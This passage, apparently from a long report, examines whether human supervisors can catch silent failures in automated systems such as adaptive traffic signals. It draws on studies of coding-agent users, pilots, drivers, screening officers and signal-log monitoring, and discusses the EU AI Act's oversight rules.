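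That interpretation is plausible, but the logs aren't enough to confirm it. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting the agent, so interruptions were bound to be rare at first. They could rise later because users switch from refusing actions to interrupting, even if they stop the agent no more often overall. Anthropic adds that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, and that the default setting pushes beginners towards approvals. Heavy users are also unusual. The auto-approve figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published the study in February had averaged about five a day. Users who disliked working this way may have quit long before reaching that total.

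Users who interrupt the agent have not necessarily caught a mistake. In 32 per cent of interruptions they supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 per cent they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had got enough help to carry on alone. Even experienced users left more than 90 per cent of turns uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. If their reasons for interrupting were typical, they stepped in with context or corrections in roughly 3 per cent of turns. Interrupting so rarely may be right if the agent seldom goes wrong, but the study did not measure how many errors users missed.

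Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People may have intervened less because the agent needed less help. Interventions can therefore rise or fall under good supervision, and without a count of the errors, neither change is much evidence of the supervision's quality.

Approvals are also a poor measure of supervision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. They may then approve every action while supervising almost none of them. Anthropic argues on related grounds against rules that require approval of every action. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but approval fatigue is a good reason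 to take it seriously. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that agents as now designed weaken the abilities their supervisors need.

### Missed defects in a controlled experiment

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a coding agent's work so they could count how many went unnoticed. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks to do with the agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the required tests in two, and contained a silent defect that the tests did not reveal in the other two. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

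They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 usable tasks (39 per cent). In most of the others, they did some checking, but not the kind that would have helped.

| Stage reached with a silent defect | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
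| Fixed it after these steps | 26 |

Two more participants made fixes after general checking or inspecting the code directly. The largest drop-off was in 25 tasks where participants did some extra check but not a relevant one. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Similarly, an operator who keeps opening a junction's status panel may not discover that its detector is undercounting.

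Participants' confidence ratings did not help identify the tasks they had failed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, although finding and fixing a defect also takes time.

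The experiment is also evidence against a simple link between experience and careless checking. People who often used AI agents were no better or worse at fixing silent defects than people who seldom did, though a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected among 36 participants. Better programmers found more defects. The success rate rose from 28 per cent in the first round of three tasks to 51 per cent in the second, after participants had seen their first results. They did extra checks about equally often in both rounds, so counting checks alone would not have shown the improvement.

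A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, the success rate was about the same before a visible failure (39 per cent) as after it (40 per cent). These results give reason to doubt that a visible failure by a traffic controller would keep its operators watchful for long, and reason to run a larger experiment.

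Most of these Claude Code users were developing software, and none were infrastructure operators. Developers can usually test their changes before release and often undo them afterwards. They choose the task, know roughly what the result should look like, and tend to hear from the agent when it is unsure. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. A traffic operator may be responsible for hundreds of junctions whose controllers never ask for clarification, and any poor decision they make immediately affects drivers and pedestrians.

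## Can supervisors still take over after long reliance on automation?

Noticing a failure and handling it are separate abilities. In the coding experiment, some participants recognised a silent defect but did not fix it. A traffic operator who has not set a green time for years might spot a growing queue promptly but not know what to do.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic account of why automation can make an operator's job harder. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, where software runs the process in normal conditions and a person takes over in abnormal ones. Her argument has four steps:

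1. Designers automate the work they know how to automate. The operator is left to monitor it and to take over when something goes wrong.
2. Operators who no longer run the process by hand get less practice, so their skills fade.
3. They take over when the process is already misbehaving, which demands more skill than normal running.
4. The most successful systems, where operators intervene least, may therefore need the most investment in training.

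The skills needed to take over include manual control and knowledge of the process. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and in few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator who only monitors may become a beginner again. Such operators also forget how the process behaves, because people recall knowledge best when they use it often. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned through manual control, and that later generations would not have those skills.

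Bainbridge relied more on reasoning and examples than on measurements, so each step of her argument needs evidence from elsewhere. The first two steps do not hold everywhere. At one automated plant she knew of, operators on the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present. Practice also depends on how many controllers one person supervises. If a controller fails once per 10,000 hours, a person supervising one controller will see a failure about once every five working years, while a person supervising 100 will see about 20 a year. Traffic operators are closer to the second case, although they get no practice from failures they don't notice.

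The third step partly reflects selection, since people get the cases that the automation can't handle. But some takeovers are easy, such as switching a junction to a fixed plan for scheduled roadworks. Automation that keeps working can also help in an emergency. Bainbridge cites a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions, but more deeply when the aircraft had an emergency. Johannsen and Rouse suggested that the autopilot freed the pilots to think.

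The 2014 meta-analysis described earlier fits Bainbridge's argument, since people performed worse after the automation failed completely if it had been doing more of the work. However, most laboratory experiments are too short for skills to fade much, so those participants probably had trouble because they had lost track of the situation.

### Airline pilots without their automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots had flown 17,844 hours on average, including 623 in the previous year. A second pilot did routine tasks on request but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

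To test hand control, the researchers had each pilot fly an arrival three ways: on autopilot, by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make), and by hand without one. Each pilot had three course, three speed and three altitude assignments in each condition.

| Errors during the arrival | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, without flight director |
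|---|---|---|---|
| Off course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| More than 10 knots off the assigned speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| More than 300 feet off the assigned altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and neither was the effect of recent practice. The pilots' hand control had held up well even though only two of the 16 ever practised with all these aids switched off, but a moderate decline could easily go undetected in a sample of 16. The pilots had more trouble when they abandoned a landing and climbed away, a particularly busy phase of flight. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments.

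The pilots did worse at the mental work. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft along it, and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons. All 16 had trained thoroughly with beacons, but none still practised with them. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it. After that, seven misjudged the point where a crew must abandon the landing if it cannot see the runway, six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

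Nearly all the pilots could still operate the equipment, so they had evidently not forgotten which controls to use. They made their serious errors when they failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

The researchers also introduced three instrument faults and disabled the warnings that would normally announce them. These tests separated noticing from handling most clearly.

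| Pilots out of 16 who | Altimeter that lagged | Heading indicator that was off | Blocked airspeed sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Visibly checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Strayed from the altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Seven of the 11 pilots who checked another altimeter still strayed from their assigned altitude. The recorded number of checks may be slightly low, because the researchers counted a check only if the pilot mentioned it or turned their head.

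The airspeed fault was harder because every airspeed display in the cockpit was wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Eight pilots resolved the problem after at most two warnings, but the other eight had between four and 13.

It is unclear how much of this the pilots had lost through automation, because nobody had given them the same tests earlier in their careers. Some might always have struggled at an unfamiliar airport without a copilot's advice. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) did have a baseline, because they trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them again. According to Casner and colleagues, well-learned hand control survived surprisingly well, but mental skills such as recalling procedures and tracking the aircraft's position had deteriorated significantly.

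Pilots whose thoughts drifted from the flight more often also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The sample was small, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their skills by actively following what the computer does. Alternatively, easily distracted people may make more errors however well they have kept their skills.

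American regulators let a pilot go almost two years without flying and still fly under visual rules with no passengers, but the limit for instrument flight is six months, according to Casner and colleagues. That difference fits the 1971 findings. However, the 16 pilots in the newer study flew regularly, so a limit on inactivity would not reveal that they had stopped navigating for themselves.

More training does not necessarily solve the problem, though Bainbridge thought the most reliable systems might need it. Pilots who said their airline's refresher training covered puzzling instrument readings handled the three faults no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues think the training may have covered only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies.

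Her concern about later generations is still unresolved. These pilots had done 73 per cent of their flying in aircraft with a flight management computer, but they had also flown an average of roughly 4,800 hours without one. Someone who learns to fly today may never get that experience. Casner and colleagues caution that their findings on hand control might not apply to future pilots if training emphasizes it less.

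### Regaining control and understanding the situation

A skilled supervisor also needs to know what is happening when they take over. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

Researchers have studied sudden takeovers most closely in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Most of the results came from systems that are more advanced than partial driving automation and let drivers do other things until the car prompts them to take over. Takeover time runs from that prompt, or from the critical event if there is no prompt, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

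The mean times in the 520 sets of results ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Drivers did not always respond as fast as they could. The longest mean came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, and in studies that compared short and long warnings, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average when they had more time. Holding a phone or other device added about 1.33 seconds.

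Drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. A driver who has not had to take over for months is probably more like one doing it for the first time, so experiments with repeated trials may underestimate takeover times. Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that individual times could be much longer than these averages. EE World reports that in a study by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over in non-critical situations.

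A fast takeover can still be a poor one. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) defines takeover time as ending with the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually identify as turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way. A driver can do either before checking the mirrors or working out why they need to take over.

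Drivers who take over from automation need several seconds to understand the road. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* describes a simulator experiment in which some drivers were always in control and others took over 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. Those who took over needed at least eight seconds to anticipate hazards as well as those who had been driving all along. In another simulator experiment, drivers played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself. Those with four seconds' warning looked at 29 per cent of the hidden hazards, and those with six seconds looked at 47 per cent. Lu, Happee and de Winter cite research finding that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain awareness.

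In the studies that Liang and colleagues compared, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, but the warning times researchers recommended were about six seconds longer than that. The extra time lets drivers understand the situation, but it also has to cover the manoeuvre itself, so it doesn't show exactly how long understanding takes.

These experiments test how drivers recover from a short period of inattention, not how they take over after their skills have faded over years of automation. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car.

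The gap is likely to be much wider for a traffic operator, but the delay usually matters less. At the earlier junction, where a faulty detector made the main-road queue grow by 100 vehicles an hour, an operator could switch to a fixed plan in seconds but might need half an hour to work out what was wrong. During that time the queue would grow by 50 vehicles, which the right plan would then clear in about 18 minutes. A wrong diagnosis could be worse than a slow one, for instance if the operator lengthened the green light for traffic heading towards a road blocked by a crash.

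### What an organisation forgets

An organisation can lose a skill through staff turnover, even if its staff forget nothing. If a tenth of a traffic agency's engineers leave each year, only about a third of those who timed signals before the adaptive system arrived will remain after ten years. Their replacements may know how to run the system but never have calculated a timing plan. In a small team, a single retirement could remove the last person who has calculated one.

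Few studies have directly measured this loss. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* and concluded that people who rely on successful automation can lose their knowledge of the process through inactivity, then struggle when the technology fails. They also question how far research on plane crashes and nuclear accidents applies to office work. The same question applies to a traffic department, where much of the work is also done at a desk.

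*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a way for organisations to score the risk before they automate a job. Its score for the loss of tacit knowledge, the judgement people build through years of practice, combines how hard the knowledge is to write down, how hard it would be to recover and how much errors matter. By default, this score rises by 0.03 a year on a scale from 0 to 1. One example job starts at 0.56, so in just under five years it would pass 0.70, the point at which the paper recommends keeping the human role.

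The weights behind these figures come from a consensus among staff at Santander's AI lab, and the jobs are stylised examples, so the figures do not show that knowledge disappears at that rate. The method also scores lost resilience separately, taking manual fallbacks into account. By default this risk falls each year, on the assumption that AI will become more reliable, but it could easily rise if nobody ever uses the fallback.

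A junction's fallback plan can go out of date even if the equipment still works. In the earlier example, the fixed plan gives the main road 53 seconds of green and the side road 27. Suppose side-road traffic grows over several years from 450 to 600 vehicles an hour, while main-road traffic stays at 900. The adaptive controller would divide the green 48 to 32, which is enough for both roads. The fixed plan lets only 533 vehicles an hour through from the side road, so the queue there would grow by 67 vehicles an hour while the fallback was running. Nobody would have a reason to notice the problem before then unless they had tested the plan or compared it with recent traffic counts.

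After the 2009 collision, Washington Metro had to do without an automated system, and its operators drove the trains by hand for 15 years. It probably recovered more easily than many organisations would, because every train already had an operator in the cab. An agency that has lost its signal-timing engineers would have to hire or train new ones while the junctions ran on old plans.

For traffic staff, some of these claims rest on data and others only on analogy:

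| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Many agencies lack the staff to run adaptive signals well, and some rely on suppliers for difficult changes | Data, mainly from what agencies reported in 2010 |
| Engineers become worse at diagnosing and re-timing a junction if they stop doing it | Analogy with pilots |
| Operators need much longer to understand a fault than to switch modes | Analogy with drivers and plant operators |
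| Retirements and untested fallbacks leave an agency unable to recover | Reasoning, without measurements from traffic agencies |

Pilots are probably the most useful comparison, because diagnosing a fault at a junction also involves recalling a procedure, tracking a changing situation and comparing sources that disagree. But an engineer can usually consult a manual or phone the supplier, and can set the junction to a tolerable fixed plan in the meantime. An engineer who has forgotten as much as those pilots had might therefore take an afternoon to fix a problem that once took an hour, causing delays rather than a crash.

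## What keeps supervision working, and when should a system do without it?

An engineer who has forgotten how to time a junction's signals can look it up, but only after noticing that the junction needs attention. Employers can try to help supervisors notice problems by training them on failures, giving them periods of manual control, planting artificial faults, monitoring their attention or providing better data. Each measure helps with only some lapses, and the training experiments lasted only hours. When a failure causes harm within seconds, even a well-trained supervisor may be too slow, so the system needs other protection.

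### Training that includes failures

A supervisor who has never seen automation fail may not know what its failures look like. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether experiencing failures during training works better than being warned about them. They had 24 engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, and later excluded one for not following instructions. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check this advice by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and a graph of recent readings.

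The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail. During an hour of practice, the aid missed two of ten faults for half the students and caught all ten for the others. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warning only | Warning and missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while no alarm was showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
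| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |

The groups were very small, so 80 and 18 per cent probably mean 8 people out of 10 and 2 out of 11, but the difference on the first missed fault is still too large to be explained by chance. It had disappeared by the second, presumably because the other students had learned the same lesson from the first. In a real plant, the first missed fault might cause an accident, so it is better for operators to learn the lesson in training.

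The training did not help with the false diagnosis. About 74 per cent of the students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Both groups had looked at only about 60 per cent of the readings they needed to verify earlier diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper with the opposite result. False diagnoses in training led people to check diagnoses more thoroughly, but not to check more while no alarm was showing.

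Training therefore seems to improve only the kind of checking that catches the failures it includes. A course for traffic operators would need to include an undercounting detector, a misleading recommendation and a failed switch to the fallback plan, because practice with one may not carry over to the others.

A fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had checked every reading that could have disproved it, so more checking would not have prevented every error. This fits the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, although the earlier experiment suggests that training can reduce one of its causes.

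These results seem to conflict with the 1992 flight simulation, in which people experienced dozens of failures and still monitored poorly. Feedback may explain the difference. Bahner and colleagues had the students write down every fault during practice and told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done, so they knew what they had missed. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, also found that failures affect people more strongly than reliable operation does, which is encouraging for this kind of training. But the students took the test the same day they trained. If trust recovers after a failure, as it did in Lee's pasteurisation plant, the benefit may fade over months of uneventful work.

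### Brief returns to manual control

Another way to keep people familiar with a task is to hand it back to them now and then. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tried this in a flight simulation with tracking, fuel and engine-monitoring tasks. Participants worked for three half-hour sessions while automation monitored the engines. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the monitoring for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took over. The control groups never did.

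In the first 40 minutes with the automation, all the groups detected few of its failures. Two of the groups then took manual control for ten minutes, and both detected significantly more failures afterwards than before. The result was similar whether everyone took over or only the weaker monitors did, so an organisation could perhaps save effort by giving extra practice only to people who need it.

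The experiment doesn't show why the break helped. Taking over may have reminded participants what normal gauge readings look like, or any change of task might have made them more alert. The experiment also tracked participants for only about 40 minutes afterwards, and a traffic agency would want to know whether a period of manual control still helps two months later.

In a traffic department, the obvious equivalent is to have an engineer run a junction on its fallback plan for a few signal cycles and work out the green times by hand. At ten minutes per junction, 100 junctions would take nearly 17 hours of staff time a month. The exercise would also test the fallback plan and could show that it no longer suits the traffic. However, any switch between modes could lead to a mistake like the one that left MISO's state estimator idle in 2003, so the person who switches a junction to manual should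 have to confirm that it has returned to adaptive control.

Periods of manual control are a poor idea where people do the task much worse than the automation or where even a brief error is dangerous. Pilots, for example, can practise handling instrument failures in a simulator instead.

### Artificial targets in airport screening

Airport security officers inspect X-ray images of thousands of harmless bags for each one that contains a weapon. People detect fewer targets when targets are rare, partly because they become more inclined to decide that nothing is there. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. This makes targets less rare, gives officers regular feedback and lets the airport measure their hit rate, the share of targets they find. At many airports that follow EU rules, officers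 who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they can resume screening.

Officers might learn to recognise the fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated 600 of these images from a European airport. About 34 per cent either contained a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much less common when the software had placed the target in a bag (8 per cent) than among loose items in a tray.

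Officers at that airport found 88 per cent of the artificial targets. If they found all of the 34 per cent that were unrealistic, they found only about 82 per cent of the realistic ones. This is a worst case, since an odd-looking target isn't necessarily easy to find, but it shows how much flawed images could inflate the hit rate. Individual scores also vary by chance. An officer with a true hit rate of 88 per cent would typically find between about 82 and 94 of 100 artificial targets.

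The study measured how realistic the images looked, not whether artificial targets help officers find real weapons. There are good reasons to expect that they do, but real weapons are too rare for an airport to confirm it easily.

The EU also limits officers to 20 minutes of X-ray image inspection at a time, to prevent the vigilance decrement. The doctoral thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how officers' performance changes over time, and that longer periods would be more practical for many airports. The limit would do little for an operator who makes a few brief checks an hour.

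Traffic agencies could adapt the idea by feeding false detector data to an operator's display while the real controller keeps using the true data. This would show them how many faults their staff miss, which no survey of adaptive signals has measured. A reliable estimate would need a fair number of tests. If a team found all of 20 planted faults, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

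The greatest danger of planting faults to test operators is that they dismiss a real fault as another test. The software should therefore identify a planted fault as soon as the operator responds, and operators should treat any fault not identified this way as real. If the tests all look alike, operators may also learn to find only that kind of fault.

### Cameras that monitor the driver

A driver-monitoring camera checks whether the driver is paying attention, but it does not make the driver's task easier. It tracks the head and eyes and warns the driver after they look away for too long. This measures attention more directly than a steering-wheel sensor, which some Tesla drivers learned to trigger with a knee. In tests that the American Automobile Association published in 2022, camera systems warned inattentive drivers much sooner than steering sensors did, although drivers could fool both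 kinds to some extent.

How well a driver-monitoring camera works depends heavily on the rule for when to issue a warning. Ford's BlueCruise restarted its count of time spent looking away after every brief glance at the road. Software could instead add up that time and, for example, issue a warning when the total reaches ten seconds within any half-minute. A driver who looks at the road for 0.2 seconds in every five would then get a warning after 10.4 seconds, but would never have got one under BlueCruise's rule. A stricter rule would also produce more unnecessary warnings, which drivers might come to resent or ignore.

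A rule based on where drivers look cannot detect a driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else. A warning also has to come early enough for the driver to regain awareness of the road. Two seconds before a collision, a warning may give the driver time to notice the danger but not to avoid it.

Cameras that film the operator would be less useful in a traffic control room, where an operator may reasonably look away from a junction for 20 minutes. A log of which traffic camera views the operator opened would be better evidence of their supervision. But an employer has to check such records regularly, and Uber's managers seldom checked the video of their test drivers.

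### Signal logs that can reveal silent failures

Automated traffic signal performance measures are statistics that software calculates from a log of events at a junction. The controller records when each light changes, when a vehicle reaches or leaves a detector and when a pedestrian presses the button. Kittelson, the engineering firm that led a recent national study of these measures, says the system can collect these events up to ten times a second, or up to 900 times in the 90-second signal cycle of the earlier example.

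By matching vehicle arrivals with the state of the lights, the software can calculate the share of vehicles that arrive on green. It can also show whether a green ended because traffic ran out or because it reached its maximum length, and how long pedestrians waited after pressing the button. It can compare today's figures with past averages and alert an engineer to a large difference. Unlike an operator's glance at a camera, the log covers every cycle, including those overnight.

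If the detector in that example suddenly began to miss half the traffic, an alert for any change of more than, say, 10 per cent would flag it.

A gradual failure can occur without triggering the same alert. Suppose dirt builds up on a camera so that it counts 2 per cent fewer vehicles each week, while traffic stays constant. After 34 weeks it counts about half of them. But if the software compares each week with the average of the previous four, the count is never more than about 5 per cent below that average, so the 10 per cent alert never goes off. A comparison with the same week last year would reveal the problem, if the agency still had the data.

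The statistics also depend on the detectors they are supposed to check, so engineers still need an independent source, such as manual counts from video or location data from phones and vehicles. Vehicle data can arrive late, however, and can cover too few vehicles on quiet rural roads.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Study Found Predictive Tool Improved Signal Maintenance Effort and Increased Arrival-on-Green Rate* (2025), a summary of a national study, reports that continuous data can catch errors that technicians might miss on short visits. In Utah, staff at the state's traffic operations centre check signals daily, find problems before the public complains and respond faster to complaints. A tool that used the data to adjust the timing between junctions raised the share of vehicles arriving on green along one Utah corridor from 79 to 87 per cent.

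That last figure shows that the measures can improve traffic, but it provides little information about silent failures. Measuring how well the software and its users find these failures would require a test with planted detector faults.

### Who watches the monitor?

An alert is useful only if someone reads it. The National Academies' *Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (NCHRP Synthesis 659, 2026) provides the best available evidence on whether anyone does. The report surveyed the transport departments of all 50 states and the District of Columbia in February 2025, and 42 replied. Of those, 33 had measures based on their own controllers and detectors. Only six of the 33 covered almost all their signals, while 12 had a pilot or a few junctions.

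The researchers asked the 33 departments how often they reviewed the reports for possible timing changes, and how often they monitored alerts about broken equipment:

| | Performance reports | Equipment alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 3 | 13 |
| Several times a week | – | 6 |
| Weekly | 1 | 1 |
| Several times a month | – | 2 |
| Monthly | 1 | – |
| Yearly | 2 | – |
| As needed | 26 | – |
| Not actively monitored | – | 8 |
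| Not applicable | – | 3 |

Nineteen departments checked equipment alerts at least several times a week, so someone is watching many of these systems. But 26 of the 33 reviewed performance reports only "as needed", with no regular schedule. If that means after a complaint, the data help the engineer explain a problem that a driver has already found. Handling calls from the public was indeed one of the most common uses of the data, at 26 departments.

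A silent failure is more likely to show up in the performance reports than in the alerts, because the equipment may appear healthy. The lack of regular review is therefore a bigger weakness than the alert figures suggest. Pedestrians may be the least protected, because only 11 departments regularly used the report on pedestrian delay. Most would have trouble noticing a controller that had learned to make pedestrians wait.

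Staffing explains much of this. Of the 35 departments that used performance measures of any kind, 11 had no staff dedicated to them and another eight had less than one full-time post. Seventeen provided no formal training. When asked what stopped them managing signals more proactively, 27 of 33 chose limited staff, while only two questioned the practical usefulness of the reports. Three departments (Utah, Georgia and Connecticut) said the measures were a well-established part of daily work.

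If a department has 1,000 signals and each produces one alert every ten days, staff receive 100 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, investigating them would take nearly 17 hours a day, or about two people doing nothing else. With less than one full-time post for this work, staff would have to ignore most of the alerts, much as Washington's train controllers did. Ranking alerts by likely harm would help, and so would repairing the detectors that cause the most alerts.

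This survey comes closer than the earlier ones to measuring how often signal engineers check their systems, but it still relies on one respondent per department, usually in a central office. Florida, for example, leaves daily review to local agencies, so a state's answer may understate how much checking goes on. The survey also covers signals of all kinds, and only 20 of the 42 departments used adaptive control. Most importantly, the figures support the claim that checking is infrequent in many places, but they don't show whether it has declined, because nobody asked the same departments how often they checked five years earlier.

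The monitoring software can also fail, as FirstEnergy's alarms did in 2003. A simple precaution is to have the software send a test alert every morning to a named person, who investigates if it doesn't arrive. A missing daily alert is easier to notice than the absence of alerts that come at random.

### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret, disregard or override its output, and stop the system safely. Suppliers must also enable overseers to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system's output ("automation bias"). Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system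 must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk those AI systems intended as safety components in managing road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. The preamble describes these components as ones that directly protect the infrastructure, or people's health and safety, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, and gives water pressure monitoring as an example.

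On that description, an AI system that detects a slow pedestrian and holds traffic back would probably qualify. A learned controller that only divides green time might not, particularly if separate equipment prevents conflicting greens. An ordinary vehicle-actuated signal, which follows rules an engineer wrote, is probably not an AI system under the Act. Cars have their own safety legislation, so Article 14 does not apply directly to partial driving automation.

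These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III. The rules therefore have no track record yet for infrastructure.

The experiment by Bahner and colleagues gives some reason to doubt the provision on automation bias, because most students followed the aid's false diagnosis despite a warning to cross-check it. A supplier that only adds a paragraph on automation bias to the manual should expect little effect. Suppliers would probably do better to include failures in the training and make independent evidence easy to see.

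### Is human oversight a real safeguard?

Articles 14 and 26 reflect the view that human oversight works if supervisors have enough time, the right information and the authority to act. Some evidence supports this view. Thackray and Touchstone's students, who had clear instructions and enough time, all found the first aircraft pair that the computer missed. Utah's traffic staff have detailed logs and an established routine for using them. Many supervision failures happened where one of these conditions was missing. The officers on the Royal Majesty lacked a prominent alarm, and Washington's train controllers lacked time to investigate thousands of alerts.

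The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green argues against relying on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and he argues that people mostly cannot do this job. The policies may then do harm by giving officials and the public false confidence, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system. They also shift responsibility from the agency that chose the system, and the company that built it, to the employee who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

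The Uber crash in Tempe illustrates the last point. The NTSB criticised both the operator and the company. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, but Uber had given her a monotonous task that people are known to do badly.

Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, rather than simply remove people. The public should be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead. His examples are mainly decisions about individuals, in places such as courts and welfare offices. A judge may never learn whether a risk score was wrong, whereas a traffic engineer can count the queue. His pessimism about people's ability to oversee algorithms is therefore less convincing for slow, visible failures at a junction than for the systems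 he studied.

The two positions are closer than they look, because anyone who believes that oversight works under the right conditions should be willing to show that those conditions exist. They differ mainly on who must show this and when. Green has the better case, because naming a supervisor in a job description is no evidence that the supervisor will catch anything, and eight state departments do not actively monitor the alerts they already receive. A planted-fault test before the system goes into service, and again a year later, would provide much of the evidence he asks for at modest cost.

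An agency should also check whether a failure leaves a person enough time to respond. A growing queue usually leaves enough time to diagnose the problem. The 48 seconds at Fort Totten were not enough, so better training and clearer displays would have helped only a little.

### How driverless metros replace the human monitor

Fully automatic metros run without a driver or other staff watching the track from the train. Lille has had one since 1983 and Copenhagen since 2002. Staff in a control centre still manage the service, talk to passengers and deal with breakdowns, but they do not have to spot an obstacle and brake in time. For that, the metros rely mainly on a restricted environment, independent protection systems and the ability to stop safely.

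The trains run on their own tracks, in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences. Many systems have platform doors that open only when a train is in place, and some use sensors to detect people on the track. Designers thus remove most of the unexpected events that a driver would have to notice. This is expensive, and impossible on an ordinary street shared by pedestrians, cyclists and delivery vans.

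Independent protection means separating the equipment that drives the train from the equipment that keeps it safe. One system accelerates, brakes and stops at stations. The other calculates how fast the train can go without hitting the train ahead, and applies the emergency brake if it exceeds that speed. An error in the driving software then delays passengers rather than endangering them.

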